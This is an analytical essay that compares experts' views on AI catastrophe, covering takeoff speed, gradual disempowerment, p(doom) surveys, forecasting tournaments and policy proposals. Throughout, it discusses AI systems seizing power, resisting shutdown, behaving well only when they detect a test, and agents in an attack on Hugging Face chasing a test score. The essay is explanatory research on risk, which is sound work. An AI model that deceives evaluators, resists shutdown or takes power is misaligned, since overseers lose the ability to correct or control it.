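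Yudkowsky's answer on speed is marked because he may not expect the stage the question is about. In his story, AI could kill everyone while most people still have jobs. His view on concentration is much clearer. Christiano notes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky has often said real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

Christiano doubts that one AI system will get far ahead of the others. He thinks that by the time an AI could build nanotechnology and overpower everyone, other AI systems will have either killed people "in more boring ways" or transformed research. His view of whether AIs will turn on their makers depends on how capable they become. He prefers animal breeding to evolution as a comparison for training. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would keep those traits across the present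 range of human behaviour, and that the traits would plausibly break down somewhere far beyond it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who have a reputation as sceptics, accept in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI methods may improve suddenly and that capabilities will probably grow indefinitely. They deny that this will soon change the economy or give AI systems much power. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. They also treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and in his slides on the paper Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise attributes to them the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it, and disputes both.

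However, Narayanan and Kapoor describe only the next stage and say they don't know what comes afterwards. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but not about computers. So their "decades" is not really a rival estimate of what happens after machines can do nearly every job.

Hanson's idea of a catastrophe is the most unusual of the five. He admits, as quoted in *Linkpost what are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, that foom would be a "suboptimal outcome" from humans' point of view. But he told AI Impacts that he doesn't think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would, and that futurists should study those scenarios roughly in proportion to their likelihood. More recently, according to Faggella in *Robin Hanson*, he has warned that humanity is losing the capacity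 to adapt that once made civilizations robust. Someone with that worry could see a world where nothing changes as a worse failure than one where machines take the lead.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's position in a way that helps to separate how AIs behave from how valuable their future would be. People might fear AIs more than future humans because AIs are more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, or because AIs would make the future worthless by pursuing their values. Hanson rejects both claims, but someone could accept one without the other. For example, AIs could buy the whole planet at fair prices and cover it with paperclip factories without breaking any law, which would fit the second fear but not the first.

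The six questions leave out how people react before superhuman AI arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society caused by expecting such AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. If workers, investors and generals acted early on what they expected AI to do, society could change suddenly while AI improved smoothly. That could help people fix failures in time or distract them from doing so.

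### Why one scale fails

How fast AI takeoff will be and how likely it is to end in catastrophe are separate questions. One essay on the page *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* puts "gradualism" and "catastrophism" at opposite ends of a spectrum of predictions about takeoff speed. These labels can be misleading, because a gradualist about speed can still expect a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten describes the "gradualist torch" as passing from Hanson to Christiano, but Hanson's reported p(doom) is below 1%, while Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast as they can.

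A single scale can cover all six questions only if people fall in the same order, or exactly the reverse order, on each one, apart from ties. This means that for any three people, whoever is in the middle on one question must be in the middle on the others. That is a demanding condition, because two random rankings of five people would match or be exact reverses only one time in sixty.

Christiano, Hanson, and Kulveit and colleagues can't be placed on a single line, because the one in the middle changes with the question. On how far AIs will go against their makers, Christiano expects the worst. Hanson is in the middle, since he expects AI agents to take more than their share, as managers do. Kulveit and colleagues are at the other end, since the scenario they describe could happen even if every AI obeys. On whether people can fix failures in time, Kulveit and colleagues are the most pessimistic,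 since they think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Christiano is in the middle, since he expects people to solve many problems but perhaps not enough of them. Hanson is the most optimistic, since he trusts testing, competition and the law.

This comparison covers the futures that the three describe, not everything they believe. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that AIs will obey, and any of them may also fear a takeover.

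Placing these people on a single line would misstate how far apart they are, even where it kept them in the right order. On concentration, Hanson is far from Yudkowsky and close to Narayanan and Kapoor. On the speed of change after full automation, he is close to Yudkowsky, because he expects an economy that doubles every few months, which would remake the world within years. Christiano is also close to Yudkowsky on this question. His essay "Takeoff Speeds", which the two went through together in September 2021, places their main disagreement in the period before superintelligence exists.

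Hanson also agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about much of what will happen. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he accepts that AIs' share of wealth might keep growing without any violence, until humans live comfortably but are no longer "at the center of running our civilization". This is almost exactly what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, which they count as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. But Hanson argues that the AIs might have earned their position fairly, under the same rules that now decide which humans run things.

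According to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Hanson also worries that stopping value drift would mean becoming a "quiet" civilization, one that might not settle other stars for the next billion years. So more evidence about automation wouldn't resolve his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues, because they could agree about what happens to wages and elections and still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

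Wei Dai has described two other disagreements between Christiano and MIRI. One is about how much help people need to work out what they really value. As Dai understood it, MIRI thought people would need a lot of support and correction, which would be hard to provide but probably not impossible, while Christiano's plans left them to manage under time pressure, with superintelligent AIs sending them messages designed to mislead.

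Christiano and MIRI also disagree about whether aligned AI can keep up with unaligned AI. Christiano hoped to match unaligned systems by using the same mainstream methods, while MIRI hoped to beat them so it could stop them from starting an intelligence explosion.

Dai is more pessimistic than either on both points. He thinks people know almost nothing about how philosophical progress works, and that learning enough to build it into an AI would probably take decades even after somebody found a promising approach. He also thinks an aligned AI will be harder to design, maintain and protect from attack, because respecting complicated human values will make the AI itself more complicated.

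Someone in the discussion suggested getting around the philosophical problems by having an AI keep a group of people safe in a sealed "box" for a century, gather resources in the meantime, and then hand over control. Dai answered that the box would be hard to defend, because the people inside, unlike an AI under attack, couldn't copy themselves, move or change their design.

A scale running from Christiano to Yudkowsky would put Dai beyond Yudkowsky, which would suggest that he shares Yudkowsky's reasons, but his are mostly different. The order of Christiano and Yudkowsky also seems to depend on the question, since MIRI was more pessimistic than Christiano about people's reasoning but more ambitious about competing with unaligned AI. Dai adds that some at MIRI may have aimed high only because they thought merely keeping up would end badly, so their ambition may not have reflected optimism.

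*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also uses several dimensions, but it classifies catastrophes instead of people. The dimensions include whether anyone intends the harm and whether one agent or many cause it. The paper classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and non-linear, because small harms weaken society until one event sets off a disaster. But its pathway ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive. It leaves out the version in which people lose control but live comfortably, which is the one Hanson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about.

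### One number, different threats

A p(doom) is also a single scale, and it hides the same differences. Suppose one person, A, gives a 10% chance of an AI takeover and no chance of any other catastrophe. Another, B, gives a 1% chance of takeover and a 9% chance of gradual disempowerment. Both have a p(doom) of 10%. If a new safety technique halves the risk of takeover, A's figure falls to 5% but B's falls only to 9.5%.

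They may even disagree about whether a measure helps. Suppose putting all advanced AI under one agency halves the risk of takeover but raises the risk of gradual disempowerment by a third. A's figure falls to 5%, while B's rises to 12.5%. A third person, C, could agree with B about how likely every event is but not regard a gradual loss of influence as a catastrophe. Without the measure, C would report a p(doom) of 1%, and most people would call C an optimist.

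In December 2025, the economist Noah Smith put the risk of human extinction from AI at 0.1%. A couple of months later his figure was about 10%, as he explained to Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. The later figure also includes the collapse of civilization. He thinks his earlier estimate for that might have been 1%, so the increase was about tenfold, not a hundredfold.

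Smith had at first judged only the danger from superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about. He said his view of that risk was "still pretty much where I am", because he sees little reason for a superintelligence to kill people. But after seeing what AI agents could do, he began to worry about a "genie", his term for an extremely capable AI that carries out wishes before it has stable goals of its own. Somebody could tell it to design and release a virus. He asked Shapira to imagine Covid with a longer period before symptoms and a death rate of 90%.

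The number itself deserves little weight, because Smith said that he "badgered" several AI models until their estimates rose from 1.5% to 10%, then noticed that some human forecasters also clustered around 10%. But his stated reason for changing his mind is clear. He is worried about AI that does what people tell it to do, not AI that disobeys, so evidence that AI systems are obedient would not reassure him.

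Christiano takes the opposite view of which danger is greater. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems are much more likely to deliberately disempower humanity than humanity is to kill itself with destructive technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a probability, so they can't be placed on this scale. They compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that the true risk of an AI that pursues paperclips at everyone's expense may likewise be zero, and that research could show whether it is. This is a fair reason to do the research, but not a good reason to ignore probability estimates in the meantime, since astronomers did not ignore YR4.

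### Many equal, obedient AIs

Suppose a thousand companies and governments own equally strong AIs that can do nearly all human work, and each AI does what its owner wants. What happens next depends on the remaining questions.

Yudkowsky would probably say that this situation is very unlikely, because nobody knows how to make such AIs obedient. If it did arise, most of his argument wouldn't apply to the AIs that already existed. He would presumably still worry about the next generation. Among a thousand equals, no careful owner could stop the others from building something stronger, and one of them might eventually build a system it couldn't control.

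In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future, including 22 points from AI takeover. His figures imply a chance of roughly 31% (24 of the remaining 78 points) that humanity spoils its future if there is no takeover. This estimate fits the question only loosely, because it also covers worlds where one owner is far ahead of the others.

Smith's worry is strongest here. If each of the thousand owners has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ordering a plague in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10%. The other owners' AIs could look for the virus and design vaccines, so the outcome depends largely on whether they can do this faster than the virus spreads.

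Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in charge, would find the situation less strange, except for the claim that AI can do nearly all the work. They would predict heavy job losses in some occupations, more inequality and surveillance, and perhaps a weaker democracy. *AI as Normal Technology* calls such harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they ask for stronger justification before governments restrict AI because of harms that haven't happened yet. They explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, but the situation is hard to discuss without it because the thousand owners' armies would obey an order to end an election.

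Hanson expects a future close to this, which he calls "lawful capitalism". In Quillette he divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need, and everyone else. Almost everyone today is in the last group. If the change came suddenly, these people would lose their wages and most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He doubts that local taxes could pay for a basic income everywhere, because the AI economy might be concentrated in a few places. He prefers insurance that draws on a worldwide portfolio of assets and pays out only if AI suddenly takes most jobs.

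Hanson would also question whether the AIs should have owners. He thinks it unwise to enslave AIs that could resent it, and he argues that freeing them would cost little because competition would keep their wages low. He is less worried about AIs that persuade people on their owners' behalf. He says that advertisers already outmatch any individual, and that people are protected because they hear from many competing persuaders and can ask others whom to believe.

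Kulveit and colleagues describe this situation and think people could lose their influence even if every AI obeys. They propose measuring the loss by tracking how many major company decisions AIs make, how much money AIs spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AIs.

Hanson would expect all these figures to rise too, so a rise wouldn't show which account is right. A better test would be whether owners can take back decisions they have handed to AI. Suppose a board has let an AI run its company for twenty years and now wants human managers again. If it can find competent ones and the company survives, Hanson's picture of owners and their agents still holds. If nobody is left who understands the business, or rivals would bankrupt the company within a month, the board still owns the company but no longer controls it.

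## What surveys and debates show about how opinions cluster

The six questions are logically separate, but people's answers to them could still be correlated. If nearly everyone who expects AI to resist shutdown also expects a catastrophe, a single scale from unworried to worried describes most people well enough, and Hanson and Kulveit are exceptions that are hard to place on it.

### The case for one scale

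The best support for this idea comes from Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and he looked at which answers went together.

Field found two clusters of views, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

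It makes sense for such beliefs to go together, since one underlying opinion about what AI is could produce them all. For example, a tool with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off, and an AI that people can always switch off is unlikely to kill them.

Public arguments about existential risk also have two fairly clear sides. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, with the reasoning behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and only 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The two were incompatible in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships.

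A single number is also useful to anyone who has to make a decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how high a p(doom) a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. Such a planner needs a total. So does a government considering a treaty to stop all advanced AI, because the treaty would prevent takeovers, AI-designed plagues and gradual disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds, but a rough total may still be better than none.

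People's p(doom) figures are comparable only if they cover the same outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Christiano at about 50%, which is close to his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future by any route, but more than double his estimate for an AI takeover.

### How closely the answers go together

Field's clusters are looser than their names suggest. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

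Field compared pairs of statements but did not run a factor analysis, the standard way to measure how much a single underlying scale explains. A simple calculation suggests what one might show for the five statements in his two clusters. If every pair had a correlation of *r*, after reversing the statements that point the other way, the best single scale would capture (1 + 4*r*)/5 of the variation in the answers, which is 40% if *r* is 0.25 and 60% if it is 0.5. Field chose these five because they correlated most strongly, so one scale would probably capture less of the variation across all nine.

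The statements also fall into clusters more neatly than the people do. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These statements belong to opposite clusters, yet at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that a 1% risk deserves research and that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

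About 57% agreed with another statement, that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about. Field found that this belief hardly correlated with the others, so it fits neither cluster. This belief matters to the dispute over gradual disempowerment because Barnett's suggestion that a peaceful loss of human power could be good is much more attractive to someone who thinks AI lives have value.

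AI safety researchers, the most worried respondents, disagreed with academics much more about whether AIs can simply be turned off than about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. Safety researchers gave the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs" an average rating of 1.3, while academics gave it 2.9. On self-preservation drives, the averages were 3.7 for safety researchers and 3.4 for academics. These averages are rough because only about ten safety researchers took part.

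Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. About 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, and causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

Views also vary within each side of the podcast study, in which Koçak and colleagues catalogued 70 different causal stories about existential risk. The main pessimistic story, in which a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for humans, came from only 12 speakers. The researchers summarize the whole debate as a single axis, "emergence versus design": either AI develops in ways its makers can't foresee, or its makers design it and can control it. Because the researchers sorted conclusions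 into optimistic and pessimistic before looking for an axis, and matched the two sides' stories by hand, they could not have found a third side.

They also classified the disagreements between opponents, leaving out any that would disappear if another were settled. On existential risk, about 40% of the remaining disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. For example, Yann LeCun, who dismisses the danger, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible, both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

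Values may play such a small part because almost everyone opposes extinction. They matter much more in Hanson's dispute with Kulveit and colleagues. When the podcast guests discussed AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were about values, though that sample was small.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI don't fit on a single scale. It used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers, to identify four groups in a 2024 sample of 5,255 adults. The group most concerned about AI also trusted it least, but took a middling view of AI drivers. A less concerned group was much more sceptical of AI drivers, so ranking people by overall worry would put their views on self-driving cars in the wrong order. Few of these adults are specialists, and the study contains little about superintelligence.

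### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed only because they had not heard each other's best arguments, a long discussion should bring their views closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, has tested this twice.

A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity brought together 169 people. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much, despite four months of discussion and rewards for sharing their best arguments.

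A smaller and more intensive project followed in April and May 2023. The institute published it in March 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", and its authors summarize it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven people who were worried about AI worked for eight weeks with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. These were the median answers:

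| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. "Severe harm" covers extinction, a major fall in population, and very low self-reported well-being.

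The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, and many participants said something other than the discussion had changed their minds. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Such stubbornness isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents described some change of belief, 24% none, and 41% said it was complicated.

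The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

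The two groups wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. News that reassured one group might therefore not change the other's view. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the evidence the sceptics asked for, although the agents were pursuing a test score more than power.

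Forecasts for the next few years explained little of the gap between sceptics and the concerned group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the important differences were about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected different starting points. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and put more trust in long theoretical arguments.

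A reader of the summary suggested that this trust might not come from temperament. Sceptics can point to the past, but anyone predicting something unprecedented has to explain why the past is a poor guide, which takes a longer argument. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both readers have a point, and the superforecasters' refusal to change their views is some evidence against the concerned group's case.

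The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group's final estimate for 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but over a thousand years the estimates were 40% and 30%. The longer question also covered milder harms, so it is unclear how much of the narrowing came from the extra time. Still, people who disagree sharply about p(doom) this century can give similar estimates for the next thousand years.

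The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from 2022 with the answers to 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so their records don't settle which group is right either.

### The institute's newer panel

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Two experts whose best guesses are ten years apart may therefore have largely overlapping ranges, so putting them in separate camps would be misleading.

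In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Asking about each case separately helps to distinguish people who expect faster progress from people who think AI is more dangerous.

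Which groups are more worried also depends on the size of the disaster. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. In the earlier projects, superforecasters had been far less worried than specialists about the end of humanity.

### Informal maps

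People in the debate have also sorted one another into camps, relying on experience instead of data.

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson divided people who worry about AI into two camps, Orthodox and Reform. The Orthodox mainly fear a misaligned AI that deceives people, and see little use in persuading the public. Reform thinkers worry at least as much about people who use AI as a weapon, and consider public support essential. Yudkowsky is now hard to place because he still fears a deceptive AI but has co-written a popular book to win support for a treaty. One forum reader agreed with six of Aaronson's statements for one camp and two for the other. The reader accepted that opinions might form two broad clusters, but worried that naming a typical point in each would pull people towards it.

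*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* sorts people along roughly a single scale into doomers, worriers and dismissers. It separates Yudkowsky from Christiano but puts Christiano in the same camp as Kulveit. The worriers' p(doom) figures run from below 0.1% to above 90%, and some want to speed up AI research while others want to stop it. Hanson would probably count as a dismisser because he thinks AI is a long way off, while other dismissers think alignment will be easy.

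Another forum post divides the public discussion of AI into three sides. Boosters fear that society will miss the benefits of AI, realists fear what powerful people will do with it, and doomers fear the end of the world. On most issues, two groups unite against the third. In a public debate in 2023, for example, the booster LeCun and the realist Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI is not an existential threat, for quite different reasons. The scheme explains such alliances well, but it has no obvious place for Sam Altman, who warns of the danger while building the technology, or for Kulveit, who fears that people will lose power even if nobody sets out to take it.

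Richard Ngo's map of alignment researchers matches the threat models most closely. His MIRI cluster, which includes Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks doom is very likely because of deceptive AI and instrumental convergence. His structural risk cluster, which includes Critch and Kulveit's co-author David Krueger, also thinks doom is more likely than not, but attributes it to competition and interactions among many systems. Christiano belongs to the more optimistic Constellation cluster, named after a shared office, which focuses on AI that seeks power. Two more clusters are closer to mainstream machine learning. A p(doom) scale would put many MIRI and structural risk researchers together, although they fear different things. Hanson is missing because the map covers only alignment researchers.

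Barnett's views don't fit neatly into any of these schemes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he listed twelve topics on which he disagreed with most people there, including whether humanity gets only one critical try. He then listed seven points on which he disagreed with other critics. For instance, he expects AIs to become able to defeat humanity and finds a takeoff of months or a few years plausible. But he thinks the most likely "takeover" is benign.

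### What the surveys leave out

Most of these samples are partly self-selected. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not answer. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project, and its staff and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the members of the project's concerned group. Podcast guests are people one host found interesting.

The studies also count different events. The 2026 panel's definition of a catastrophe would not cover an AI that permanently took power without killing anyone, or gradual disempowerment that left people comfortable. The panel did forecast whether large democracies would become authoritarian, a related question, but one about people losing power to other people rather than to AI.

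Wording can also mislead readers. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked them what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress best matched events. The institute corrected the report after critics objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

In February 2026, the organizers of a conference on existential risk asked attendees about disempowerment, but combined it with extinction. The 59 attendees who shared their answers gave a median of 25% for either event by 2100, with a range from 5% to 95%. One put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence. A critic objected that the organizers had chosen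 guests who already shared much of their outlook. Even in this like-minded group, the date when people expected human-level AI was only weakly correlated with their estimate of the risk (−0.25).

None of Field's nine statements mentioned a gradual loss of influence. One respondent raised it anyway, writing that the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that accumulate. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a takeover by unaligned AI was the most common story, but some interviewees brought up gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. Surveys that ask only about a takeover will miss these people or count them as optimists.

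### A better survey

A better survey would ask about each danger separately. A panel in late 2025 rated risks in this way, anonymously and over three rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. To distinguish the positions in this debate, the questions would also need to share one assumption and one deadline. For example:

- Assume that AI can do nearly all human work by 2040. How likely is it that AI systems seize power against their owners' wishes by 2060?
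- On the same assumption, how likely is it that people permanently lose most of their influence by 2060 although every AI obeys its owner?
- Suppose people do lose their influence this way but live comfortably. How bad is that, from 0 (not bad at all) to 10 (as bad as extinction)?
- When one company first automates all its AI research, how many months behind will its nearest rival be?

Hanson and Kulveit might give similar answers about how likely people are to lose their influence but very different ones about how bad that would be. Yudkowsky and Christiano would differ most about how far the leading AI would be ahead of its nearest rival.

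The sample would have to be large, because chance alone can produce weak correlations. With 111 people, two unrelated answers will show a correlation stronger than 0.19 in either direction about one time in twenty, and with 1,000 people that threshold falls to 0.06. Researchers could then check how well a person's p(doom) predicts the rest of their answers. If it predicted them almost as well as several separate scores did, one scale would be enough to describe people's views.

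## Policies and party politics

Each position in this debate has produced its own policy proposals, which rest on premises that the other camps often reject.

### A halt enforced by governments

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They think nobody can make one safe with current methods and that people wouldn't survive the first failure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, drafted a treaty on this basis in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. It would limit training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP:

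- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone can train freely.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have banned it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research, since better algorithms can make up for less computing power.

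Scher and colleagues argue that only a global halt would work. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty, so governments could sign it without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

A halt suits the threat of sudden takeover because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a warning. It suits Byrnes's version of that threat less well because limits on chips wouldn't stop the kind of AI he expects. The halt would then depend entirely on the ban on research, which is much harder to enforce.

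A halt would also require a great deal of central power. Hanson thinks stopping value drift would take unprecedented control over later generations. An authority able to stop AI research everywhere for decades would be close to a singleton. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could keep enforcing such limits. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they note that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI. Scher and colleagues would point to chips, which few factories can make and AI companies need by the thousand. That answer is good for now but gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

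The proposal in American politics that comes closest to a halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison.

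The ban would be permanent, whereas MIRI's treaty would last only until people could build superintelligence safely. The definition is also very broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some models already on sale arguably do.

### Tests and conditional pauses

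Christiano has promoted *responsible scaling policies*. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a company with such a policy states what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections. If its models exceed that level, it stops deploying or enlarging them until the protections improve.

Responsible scaling policies rely on people seeing signs of dangerous abilities before a catastrophe. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano guessed that very good policies, properly carried out, could cut the risk about tenfold, for example from 10% to 1%. He agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call a company "responsible" if it caused a 1% risk of extinction. He also thought voluntary promises were no substitute for regulation, since some companies won't make them and nobody checks the companies that do.

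Christiano thought a lasting global pause would reduce the risk further if it also covered chip production. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone. Chips would pile up in the meantime, so progress might be faster afterwards, and some development would move to countries with weaker rules.

One commenter objected that these policies assume companies can manage the risk of further scaling. He thought the policies would make companies look safe while they kept scaling, and would encourage governments to copy weak rules.

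That complaint can be partly checked against a bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, independent evaluators would test the most powerful models and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge to block the release. The danger would have to involve at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or injured.

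Anthropic's proposed federal AI safety law is much stronger than a promise. But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, finds it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. Anthropic's proposal would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak sees a contradiction with the company's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", though Anthropic could reply that its bill is such a law.

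The bill works only if an evaluator sees the danger in time. A system that behaves well because it detects a test would pass, as Yudkowsky expects. A model that runs companies flawlessly and puts their human managers out of work would also pass, because it wouldn't kill anyone or cause damage a court could measure.

### Waiting, liability and insurance

Hanson would leave most work on controlling AI for later, when the money saved will pay for more of it. This argument depends on how soon the danger might arrive. Money that earns 7% a year grows by about 23% in three years. If Christiano is right that there is a 15% chance of losing control within that time, the expected gain from waiting is only about 4%. Some work, such as negotiating a treaty and training its inspectors, also takes years however much money is available. Waiting is therefore a bad idea for anyone who thinks the first serious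 failure could come soon and be final.

Hanson does support two measures now, because he thinks they would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. The first is liability. Drivers who cause an accident pay if they were careless, but people who keep tigers pay for any harm the tigers do, however careful they were. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson would treat AI like the tigers and add punitive damages. An AI's owner would owe

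*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

where *H* is the harm and the law sets *M* and *F*. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, including deception by the AI, careless monitoring by its owner, and an attempt by the AI to free itself from control. Suppose an AI does $50 million of harm, *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3. With no warning signs, the owner owes $60 million. With four, the bill is almost $4.9 billion, and with all eight it is about $394 billion. Companies would have to carry enough insurance to pay.

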